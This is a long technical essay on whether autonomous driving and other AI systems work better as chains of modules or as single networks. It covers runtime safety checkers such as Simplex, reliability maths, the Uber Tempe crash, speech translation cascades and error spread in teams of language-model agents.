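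Shen and colleagues measured the effect in UniAD by scoring its tracking before and after the second phase of training, which added forecasting and planning. The tracking score fell by 5.3%. Identity switches, where the tracker treats a road user it was already following as a new one, rose from 816 to 1,381. After a switch, the forecaster loses that road user's history. Mapping improved over the same period, by 4% to 8% depending on the feature. Hu and colleagues had reported no substantial loss of perception, but they had compared the full system with the version that trains all tasks on shared features, and that version had also learned forecasting and planning.

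SparseDrive, a later system, had a similar drop in tracking but slightly fewer identity switches. Its overall mapping score fell by 2.3%. That average includes a rise in the score for road boundaries and a 7.3% fall in the score for pedestrian crossings, which matter a great deal for safety.

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to the query, which has to represent both what an object is and how it will move. After the second phase, fewer of the query's 256 numbers contributed to identifying the object. They therefore gave each object two queries, one for identity and one for motion, which exchange only positions. With this change and a closer link between object detection and mapping, tracking no longer got worse in the second phase. The average collision rate fell from 0.150% to 0.127%, though this was again an open-loop test.

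In a related approach, *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) trains separate sets of parameters for perception and planning, then merges them into one model. This improved the driving network HiP-AD in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Both remedies keep a single network but limit what its tasks share. They support joint training, but not the idea that more sharing is always better.

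### When the whole is easier to learn than a part

The theory described earlier mostly favours splitting a task, or at least labelling its intermediate steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this doesn't always hold. It studies a function that repeatedly adds its output to its input and runs again, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning. Only the last output counts as the answer.

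Their counterexample is a function with an arbitrary yes-or-no answer for each input on a list and the answer "no" for everything else. Learning a single step takes many examples, because knowing the answer for one input doesn't help predict the others. If the list has D inputs, some sets of fewer than D/2 examples will leave an error rate of at least 25%. But in the second step, the input has the first answer attached and no longer matches anything on the list. The final answer is therefore always "no", and learning the two-step task takes no examples.

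An equivalent in driving would be a detector that has to identify the make of every parked car, even though the planner passes them all at the same distance. Learning to recognise the makes takes a lot of data and doesn't improve the driving. A team that chooses its modules badly can therefore make the task harder.

Joshi and colleagues also construct the opposite case, in which the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of steps when learning from final answers alone, but only logarithmically when learning from visible steps. Which method needs fewer examples depends on whether the intermediate answers contain more or less detail than the final answer requires.

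The logarithmic growth in the same paper requires using the same function at every step. If each step has its own function, as in a pipeline of narrow models, the data needed can grow in proportion to the number of steps, even when every step is visible. This favours one general model that works through a problem in stages over a chain of specialists. But a single function that can both detect objects and plan paths has to be more complex than either specialist, so it needs more data. The theorems also assume that some function in the chosen class gets every answer right, which nobody can assume about driving.

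### Why builders moved

Several companies have explained why they moved away from many small modules. However, they sell the products they describe, and none of their explanations includes a test in which only the architecture changed.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) gives "Fewer, larger models are better" as its third lesson. The post describes early systems that had separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and recognizing when a light turned green. As these systems grew, they became "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain. Larger models learn from the data what is relevant, and they improve with more data and computing power, as language models have. Waymo uses its largest models to train smaller ones that fit on the car's computer.

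The lesson, though, is to use fewer models, not necessarily just one. Waymo calls them "specialized foundation models" and rejects a pure end-to-end network as a black box, which is why its cars also have a separate validation layer. Waymo cites its safety record in support of all ten lessons, but it's impossible to tell from that record how much this one contributed. Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single network like EMMA is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. His colleague Dragomir Anguelov said that a few large components simplify development, and that the field has not agreed on whether there should be just one.

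Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in remarks quoted by Understanding AI that the company had used explicit modules because they were much easier to debug, but had found it very hard to write human values into code. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his example of a car approaching a large puddle, which can drive through it or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. A programmer would have to assign numbers to the discomfort of the splash and the risk of the other lane for every combination of speed, visibility and traffic. A network trained on human driving can learn the trade-off from what people do. Elluswamy also said, according to Teslarati, that the network can infer whether animals on the road intend to cross or stay put, which an object list would not record.

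The puddle example is a good argument for learning the planner, but a weaker one for removing the interface in front of it, because a learned planner could make the same trade-off from an object list that included puddles.

Wayve's main argument for a single network is that it adapts more easily to new places. In an interview quoted by Understanding AI, chief executive Alex Kendall said the classical approach, which Wayve rejected in 2017, breaks driving into components and largely engineers them by hand. The claim is plausible because a network with no hand-written rules for a particular city needs less rewriting for a new one, but the article reports no comparison with a modular system moved to the same cities.

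Wayve and Tesla also appeal to the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' observation that simple methods with more data and computing power have tended to overtake carefully engineered ones. Understanding AI suggests that both companies play down the modular parts of their systems because investors like the simpler story. Wayve's diagram of its model includes a "safety expert sub-system", and the company has described adding other types of sensor to strengthen what it calls an emergency reflex.

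## The case for a general model with separate safety checks

Even companies that have moved most of the driving into one large network tend to keep a separate check on it, such as GM's guardrails or Waymo's validation layer. Pairing a general model with a simpler checker is a distinct position. Its supporters have to show that the checker works and that the system does something safe when the checker blocks a proposal, but they don't have to prove that the general model almost never fails.

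### A simple program behind a complex one

The idea is older than learned driving systems. Lui Sha set it out in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", and the design is known as the Simplex architecture. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't do the same for a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified module lets it rearrange the items in a list but not add, change or delete any, and then checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

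The 2001 paper also includes a model that shows why, when effort is limited, a good test can improve reliability more than extra versions of a program. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the paper, Foo gives the model's formula for a program's reliability as e^(−C/E), leaving out constants, where C is the program's complexity and E is the effort put into it. Suppose a team could build one version that works 90.5% of the time. If it splits the same effort between three versions, each works 74.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them is right 83.3% of the time. If the system instead uses a perfect test to pick a version with a right answer, it works 98.3% of the time. Voting beats the single version only when the total effort is enough to make that version about 96% reliable. The voting and testing figures assume that the versions fail independently, and Sha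 conceded that independence and a perfect test are both hard to achieve.

### The switching rule

Driving has no equivalent of going through the list once. Often nobody can say whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution was to check where the command leads. A command of unknown quality is safe to carry out if the simple controller could still rescue the system afterwards. The rule works as follows:

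1. Engineers write down the limits that the system must never cross, such as touching another vehicle.
2. They work out the simple controller's recovery region, which is the set of states from which it can take over and keep the system within those limits.
3. In each cycle, a monitor predicts the state that the complex controller's command would lead to.
4. If that state is in the recovery region, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the simple controller's command replaces it.

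Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, and the simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The monitor runs ten times a second, so the car travels 2 metres between checks. At 43 metres from the lorry, the complex controller issues a command to hold speed. This would bring the car to 41 metres, so the monitor allows it. At 41 metres, the complex controller issues the same command, which would bring the car to 39 metres, too close to stop in time. The monitor blocks the command, and the simple controller brakes, stopping the car 1 metre short of the lorry.

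Most machines have more variables than speed and distance. Sha's method represents their recovery region as an ellipsoid, the set of states x for which xᵀPx ≤ 1. The vector x lists each variable's distance from its target, and engineers choose the matrix P so that xᵀPx keeps falling while the simple controller is running the machine. A machine that starts inside the ellipsoid therefore stays inside it and settles at the target. Software finds the largest such ellipsoid that fits within the limits.

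A better backup gives the complex controller more freedom. If the simple controller could brake at 8 metres per second squared, it would need only 25 metres to stop, and the general model could keep control for another 15 metres. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) make the same point about Simplex in general in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, and let the system choose between several certified backups to enlarge the safe region. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex and was new with the aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

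Later designs relaxed some of the scheme's requirements. In the traditional version, the simple controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The design in that paper can hand control back to a neural network and retrain it while the system runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to prove the backup correct in advance by checking it during operation. In one of that paper's case studies, neural networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

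Simplex was originally designed to let engineers test new controllers on critical equipment. It limits what an unverified controller can do, which also makes it suitable for learned models, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains. However, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system. Working out a recovery region is far harder for a car among pedestrians than for one approaching a parked lorry.

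### What a possibly perfect checker is worth

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, calculated how much reliability a simple second system can add. Their work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

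Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

If A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, they fail together at most once in 10 million demands.

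The proof starts from the fact that both can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does, which is the worst case. Whether B has a fault doesn't depend on which demand comes next, so A's failure on a demand doesn't change the probability that B has one. The probability that both fail is therefore at most the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect.

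This reasoning doesn't work for two ordinary systems, because both "A fails" and "B fails" depend on how hard the demand is. Suppose two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, but only in fog. Fog is present in 1% of scenes, and there each detector misses one pedestrian in ten. Even if the misses in fog are independent of each other, both detectors miss the same pedestrian in 1% × 1/10 × 1/10 of cases, or one in 10,000. Multiplying the overall rates would have given one in a million. The correct formula for two ordinary systems is

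P(both fail) = p_A × q_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where q_B is B's own failure rate and θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that each system fails on a given demand. The covariance is large when the same demands are hard for both, and engineers rarely know its value. With a possibly perfect checker, they don't need to.

The figure of one in 10 million is easy to misread because it averages over uncertainty about whether the checker's design has a fault. The pair never fails in this way if the checker has no faults, but it may fail as often as A alone if the checker has one. Cars in a fleet normally run the same checker software, so there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them have the fault.

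Littlewood and Rushby also add a term C for causes that make both parts fail, such as a mistaken requirement, and suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value. With the same p_A and p_B, the total is about 1 in 99,000. The checker therefore makes the system ten times more reliable, not 1,000 times as the simple product implied. Making the checker more likely to be perfect would hardly help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from C.

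### What Waymo and NVIDIA have built

In Waymo's current design, as described in December 2025, one part of the main model combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another part, trained using Gemini, interprets rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, this part can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Both parts feed a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. Waymo said in an August 2026 post that the validation layer then checks those trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

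In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said the company doesn't rely on a pure end-to-end system because even the best models still hallucinate, and a car can't start over after an error. He said such systems had not met Waymo's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Axios notes that Waymo also has a commercial interest in standards that newer rivals would find hard to meet.

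NVIDIA, which sells driving software to carmakers, runs two complete systems side by side. One is a safety-certified stack for perception and planning. The other is an end-to-end stack built on Alpamayo, a model that takes in camera images and produces written reasoning and a trajectory. NVIDIA's Matt Cragun told an industry summit in September 2026 that each stack generates its own trajectory and an arbitration layer evaluates them and picks one in real time, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese report on the event. The newest Alpamayo model has 34 billion parameters, which NVIDIA compresses to about 2 billion for use in a car.

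The arbiter's rule for choosing between the two stacks matters as much as the stacks themselves. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says in TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026) that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns the car to the simpler stack when confidence is low. Sha's rule instead depends on whether the backup can still recover. A model that has overlooked a lorry may be very confident, and an arbiter that relied on confidence alone would let it drive on. An arbiter that also checked the path against the classical stack's own perception might catch the mistake.

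### When the checker shares the model's perception

The crash in Florida shows how a checker can fail along with the model. Suppose Tesla's car had a perfect checker that compared each path with the list of detected objects. The trailer wasn't on the list, so the checker would have approved the path. This failure belongs to Littlewood and Rushby's common-cause term, and no proof about the checker's code would reduce that term. Waymo's design is somewhat exposed to this problem because its main model produces readable objects used in validation, and the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them.

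One reply is to give the checker other sources of perception, as NVIDIA does with its classical stack. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the car's speed and steering to define a zone around it. A majority of independent perception paths must confirm each object in that zone. When their results differ too much, the monitor raises a safety flag and leaves the inconsistent results out of the combined perception output.

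The majority rule can catch an error in one path, but it can also discard a correct detection. If only one of the three paths detects the trailer, the other two outvote it, and the car's safety depends on how it responds to the flagged disagreement. If all three miss the trailer, there is no disagreement to flag. The paths are also learned models, so they may fail on the same scenes.

### False alarms

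A checker can also err by intervening when nothing is wrong. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, measured both kinds of error on plans from Alpamayo 1.5, an earlier version of NVIDIA's model. They ran it in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives and collected 150 plans, each with the model's written reasoning. People then judged whether the reasoning was sound and whether the path was safe. The main test used the 100 plans with sound reasoning, nine of which had unsafe paths. Another test used 15 unsafe plans hand-picked from hazardous or unusual scenes.

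| Checker | Unsafe plans caught, of 9 | False alarms, of 91 safe plans | Hazardous-scene plans caught, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-second distance rule | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Detector of unusual camera images | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Language model comparing reasoning with path | 5 | 28 | 7 |
| The same, with the path's position in the lane | 7 | 18 | 7 |

The distance rule raises an alarm if any other road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds. It is simple enough for engineers to verify, but it missed more than half of the unsafe plans and flagged over a third of the safe ones. The best checker used Claude Opus 5.5, a general language model, to judge whether the planned path matched the manoeuvre described in the written reasoning. This checker couldn't be expected to catch the other two unsafe plans, because their paths matched their reasoning.

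Even the best result overstates how well the checker works, because Yu and colleagues left out of this test the 50 plans with unsound reasoning, which included another eight unsafe plans. False alarms are also a practical problem. Alpamayo makes ten plans a second, so a checker that flagged a fifth of the safe ones would intervene about twice a second. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary roads could be quite different, but a usable checker would need a rate thousands of times lower.

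Littlewood and Rushby explain why false alarms can require a stricter standard than missed failures. The checker can miss a failure only when the main system goes wrong, which is rare, but it can raise a false alarm at any time. In their examples, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the checker is imperfect is good enough for missed failures, but if false alarms are dangerous, the chance may have to be 1 in 1,000,000. This requirement can be relaxed if tests show that the checker seldom raises false alarms.

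In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 went into a series of stalls. A monitor was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of a faulty data connection, because such a rate seemed implausible. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its rule was valid only in normal flight.

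Suppressing alarms has its own risks. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel over Europe while other tanks held plenty. A separate component monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms. One of those computers was still sending correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier, probably with few false alarms. They recommend monitoring a quantity that closely tracks the danger and choosing a response that causes little disruption, which on the A340 would have been a warning to the pilots.

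### Having somewhere safe to go

A checker can block a wrong action but not supply the right one, so it helps only if the system can safely do nothing or something else can act instead. A reactor can shut down. Sha mentions pumps that let patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's judgement, but the pump can withhold a dose. If a checker rejects a model's reading of a scan, a radiologist can read the scan instead, provided one is available in time. A car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot reach a safe state immediately, so its fallback has to keep driving for a while.

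*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a structure with a doer, a checker and a fallback. NVIDIA's classical stack can act as a fallback that keeps driving. But the system hands over control in situations that the general model handles badly, and the case for general models is that classical stacks handle unfamiliar situations worse than general models do. The arrangement makes more sense if the fallback has a smaller job than the main model, because slowing down, keeping to the lane and stopping on the verge take much less understanding than finishing the journey.

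### How much the checker has to understand

A driving plan is easy to check only in some respects. A short program can test whether a path leaves the road or demands more grip than the tyres have. But to judge whether the car can safely pass a pedestrian at the kerb, the checker must predict whether she will step out, which is as hard for it as for the planner. A checker that works only from a list of detected objects will miss her glance at the traffic, just as a planner using that list would. To interpret the glance, the checker needs a learned model of its own.

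If the checker is a learned model, nobody can plausibly claim that it may be perfect, so the bound of p_A × p_B no longer applies. Waymo's validation layer is "AI-based" and draws on reinforcement learning, so the formula for two ordinary systems, with its unknown covariance, fits it better. The layer may still prevent many crashes, but engineers have to measure how many. This is difficult because an intervention changes what happens next, so they may never see the accident it prevented. One method is to record simulated runs without the checker and replay them with it switched on.

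The other reply is to keep the checker small and accept that it covers only part of the risk. Suppose the general model fails dangerously once in 10,000 demands, and 90% of those failures break a rule that a simple checker can test, such as keeping enough distance to stop. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the checker is imperfect, the combined failure rate is at most about 1 in 99,000. Nearly all the remaining failures are among the 10% that break no such rule, so even a perfect checker would only lower the rate to 1 in 100,000. Engineers could add a learned checker for these failures and keep the simple one as the final check, so that a mistaken approval by the learned checker could not override the stopping-distance rule.

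## Do errors grow or get caught as they pass along a chain?

The product rule makes no allowance for later modules that correct earlier ones' mistakes, but a small extension of it does.

Suppose that a stage given a correct input produces a wrong output with probability e, and that a stage given a wrong input produces a correct output with probability r, the repair rate. Let pₖ be the probability that the output of stage k is wrong. Either the stage added a new error or it failed to repair an old one, so

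pₖ = (1 − pₖ₋₁) × e + pₖ₋₁ × (1 − r) = e + (1 − e − r) × pₖ₋₁

The chain starts from a correct input, so p₀ = 0 and p₁ = e. Each further stage adds another power of (1 − e − r), and the sum of this geometric series is

pₙ = e / (e + r) × (1 − (1 − e − r)ⁿ)

With r = 0 this is the product rule again. If each stage adds an error 1% of the time, the probability of a wrong final output is as follows:

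| Repair rate | 5 stages | 10 stages | 50 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 2.5% | 4.7% | 8.6% | 23.8% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Without repair, the error rate keeps rising towards 100% as the chain gets longer. With repair, it levels off at e / (e + r), where e is the chance that a stage introduces an error and r is the chance that it repairs one it receives. When r is high, extra stages add almost no error. But no later stage can repair the last stage's errors, so even a chain with excellent repair is only about as reliable as its last stage.

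Repair also makes it easier for a pipeline to match a single network. If the network is right 99% of the time, a pipeline of five modules without repair can match it only if each module is right 99.8% of the time. If each module repairs half the errors it receives, about 99.5% is enough.

### Masking, amplification and false confidence

The formula doesn't specify how a module corrects an earlier module's error. The later module can't recover information that the earlier one discarded, so it needs some source besides the wrong output. A tracker can fill in a missed detection of a cyclist because it still has the cyclist's position from the previous frame. A planner that receives only the current object list has no record of that position.

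Some errors have no effect because no later step depends on them. If a detector labels a parked lorry as a building, the car drives past it just as it would have with the correct label. Engineers call this masking. The formula counts masking as a repair, but the fault is still there and will matter if the lorry pulls out.

Other errors grow. Suppose a detector places a cyclist correctly in one frame and 20 centimetres too far left in the next, a tenth of a second later. A tracker that computes speed from these two frames gets the cyclist's sideways speed wrong by 2 metres per second, and a forecast three seconds ahead is 6 metres off. Averaging over more frames shrinks the error but delays the system's response when a cyclist really swerves.

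The formula also ignores uncertainty, as do many interfaces between components. Suppose a classifier gives an object at the roadside a 70% probability of being a parked vehicle and a 30% probability of being a pedestrian. If it passes on only the more probable label, the planner holds its speed, even though the label is wrong in 30% of such cases if the percentages are accurate. If it passes on both probabilities, the planner can take the possible pedestrian into account. Slowing down adds a few seconds to the trip, so even a 1% chance of a pedestrian may justify it.

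Uncertainty also builds up along a chain. If three modules each have an 80% chance of being right and their errors are independent, all three are right only 51% of the time, yet the planner may receive a single definite forecast. Passing on probabilities helps only if they are accurate and the next module has learned to use them. A planner developed on definite labels may ignore probabilities.

### How a chain lost track of a pedestrian

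In March 2018, a test car running Uber's own driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's recorded data to reconstruct what each stage of the system had done.

The system detected objects with lidar, radar and cameras and classified each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The prediction stage then assigned the object a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along the lane. The stage forecast a path from this goal and the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). But when an object's class changed, the prediction stage stopped using its tracking history. It also treated every "other" object as stationary.

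| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
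| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. The system tracked her until the end but never classified her as a pedestrian. Her steady movement across the road could have made up for that mistake, since neither a stationary object nor a car keeping to its lane moves that way. But each time the system changed her class, it discarded this evidence and restarted its forecast from nothing. The changes were a sign that the classification was uncertain, but the prediction stage treated each new class as settled.

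The car could still have stopped 2.5 seconds before impact. From the recorded speeds, it was roughly 48 metres from the point of impact, and braking within the system's own limits would have taken about 42 metres. At 1.5 seconds, instead of braking, the system planned to steer to the right of an object it treated as stationary, but the woman was walking in that direction. By 1.2 seconds, when the system finally predicted that she would be in the car's path, about 22 metres remained.

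The later stages didn't catch the error either. When avoiding a collision required harder braking than the software's limits allowed, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay for fear of false alarms. After that second, braking within the limits still could not avoid the pedestrian, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

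That left only the operator to correct the error. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the drive looking down. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The Volvo's factory emergency braking, which might have served as a separate check, was off during automated driving. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the NTSB also named an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber's self-driving division as a contributing factor.

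Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its class changes. That fixed the interface, but the design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A single network has no class label to reset, but one trained on few such crossings might also have failed to predict the pedestrian's path.

### Speech translation as a test of the two designs

A crash report can show how an error travelled but not how often that happens. Speech translation gives better numbers, because researchers have built both designs for the same job and tested them on the same recordings. In the chain, one model transcribes the speech and another translates the transcript. The single model goes straight from audio to translated text. The newest single models are speech language models, general language models with an audio encoder attached.

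*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert et al., 2025) compared 12 chains, six speech language models and four older direct models on 16 sets of recordings, which covered 13 language pairs and difficulties such as accents, stuttering and background noise. Software scored most of the translations out of 100. On clean speech from one standard test set, the best chain scored 93.6 when translating out of English, and the best speech language model scored 94.7. Into English, the scores were 92.8 and 93.5. These gaps are small, since people agree with the software's ranking 90% of the time only when the scores differ by about two points.

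People also rated a leading system of each kind on 60 items in each of eight language pairs. The chain averaged 81.7, the speech language model 80.4 and the older direct model 78.3. Results for individual pairs varied far more. The chain beat the speech language model by nine points from Italian to English but trailed the older direct model by nine from English to Spanish. Papi and colleagues concluded that chains were still the most reliable design overall, although the best speech language models matched or beat them in several settings.

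A transcript leaves out tone of voice, much as an object list leaves out a pedestrian's glance. Yet chains held up better on emotional speech than all the single models except Qwen3-Omni. Access to more information didn't by itself produce better translations, perhaps because tone matters little to the translated words or because most single models don't yet make good use of it.

Splitting the job also helped OWSM, one of the older direct models. It scored 51.7 when it translated from English by itself. When it only transcribed and a language model translated, the chain scored about 92. OWSM evidently transcribed well enough but translated poorly.

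### When the transcript is wrong

Noise reversed the ranking. With other voices in the background, every system's translation quality fell by at least 38%, but five of the six speech language models held up as well as the chains or better. Papi and colleagues found from the outputs that transcription models often invented text when the audio was noisy. The language models next in the chain had no access to the audio, so they passed the invented text on or made it worse.

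Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, found the opposite for noise. Billa asked systems to answer questions or classify speech, for instance by topic, and built chains around the same language models used in the single systems. In the heaviest noise, a strong chain lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. On two of the three classification tasks, the single models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2.0 points ahead of the chain to 5.6 points behind.

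Both studies tested two of the same speech models, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, and took their noise from the same collection, so neither is an obvious reason for the disagreement. The tasks may be part of the reason, because a topic label can still be correct when several words are wrong, but a translation can't. Billa's results show this masking of errors. On clean speech, when a much smaller and less accurate transcription model replaced the original, the chain lost at most 0.7 points on the classification tasks but 2.6 points on open-ended factual questions. Masking would explain why the chains lost so little in noise when classifying text, though not why the single models lost more.

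Billa also found that one single model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its matching chain. When both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of these cases the transcript was correct, so the error came from the language model they shared. On another question, both systems mistook "mountie" for "Amante", lost the clue to Canada and answered New York instead of Toronto. Billa found the words of the transcript inside such models, which needed them to answer. A single network can therefore contain a chain of its own, in which an early mistake spreads without any interface for engineers to inspect.

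A better second stage doesn't necessarily correct a larger share of the first stage's errors. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, gave faulty transcripts of Korean questions to language models of different ability. The transcription errors lowered the scores of weaker and stronger models by a similar proportion. In Korean, one wrong character can turn a question into a different but sensible one, so nothing in the text signals a mistake to the next model. In noisy conditions, a model that worked directly from the audio did better than a chain with a roughly comparable language model.

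Each design also makes mistakes that the other avoids. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples from noisy voice commands. A chain transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down" and chose the wrong object and action. The single model got the general intention right more often, but when someone asked for rap music, it identified a music request and entered "rock", while the chain's transcript had the right word.

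In many of these comparisons, the result seems to depend on how strong the individual modules are. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) found that the best single models beat the chain on Nigerian languages with little training data. For better-supported languages, *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes a team that chose a chain because chains had performed best in the previous year's competition.

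Longer chains are at more risk of errors growing, but the choice of measure can change the result. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) tested systems that also speak the translation aloud. On one test set of translations into English, a chain of three models scored 0.646 for the translated text, against 0.838 for Qwen3-Omni. When systems were scored on the words recognisable in the spoken output, a chain of two models came first with 0.804, and the chain of three scored 0.716. The two chains used different component models, so the extra stage may not be why the longer one scored lower.

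### Teams of agents

Language-model agents pass work to one another in longer and less regular chains. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested 260 configurations, each combining one of nine language models, one of six sets of tasks and one of five structures. The structures were a single agent and four types of team, whose members worked independently, reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or both reported and debated. Prompts, tools and computing budgets were the same throughout.

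On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did 81% better, because its members could study company filings, news and operations in parallel. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the items into place and crafted the object. A team needlessly assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, and used much of its budget on messages.

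The paper's best-known figures are its error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These factors measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Kim and colleagues estimated this extra work from the text the agents generated while working. The corresponding ratio for failed tasks is only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks and independent teams failed 63.0%, a factor of 1.18. When Kim and colleagues controlled for a team's other features, the amplification factor did not significantly predict its performance.

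Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, located more precisely where a team of agents can lose information. They planted 73 pairs of conflicting figures in sets of business documents, such as two different revenues for the same company and year, and asked agents to write a report on any problems. A single agent read both figures in 50.2% of cases and reported the conflict in 16.2%. In a team where workers had to do all the reading, the workers collectively read both figures in 68.7% of cases, but the lead agent received both in only 24.4%, and the team reported the conflict in 13.2%.

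The team could miss a conflict even when no worker made a mistake, because a worker could summarise its own documents accurately and leave out a figure that mattered only in combination with another worker's. When one worker happened to read both figures, the team found 34.2% of the conflicts, against 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When the figures went to different workers, the team found 10.0% and the single agent 18.9%. Letting the lead choose whether to delegate worked best overall, finding 24.2%. Where to divide a task therefore matters as much as whether to divide it, and facts that make sense only together should go to the same module.

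### Measuring repair in agents

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted a model much like the repair-rate formula to agents that exchange messages over several rounds. They inserted one false claim and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In each round of their model, an agent has one probability of picking up the claim from its neighbours and another of dropping it. The fitted probability of dropping it was between 0 and 2.5% per round, and by the end between 82% and 100% of the agents had adopted the claim. If each stage of a pipeline repaired 2.5% of the errors it received and added errors 1% of the time, the error rate after ten stages would be 8.6%, only slightly lower than the 9.6% without any repair.

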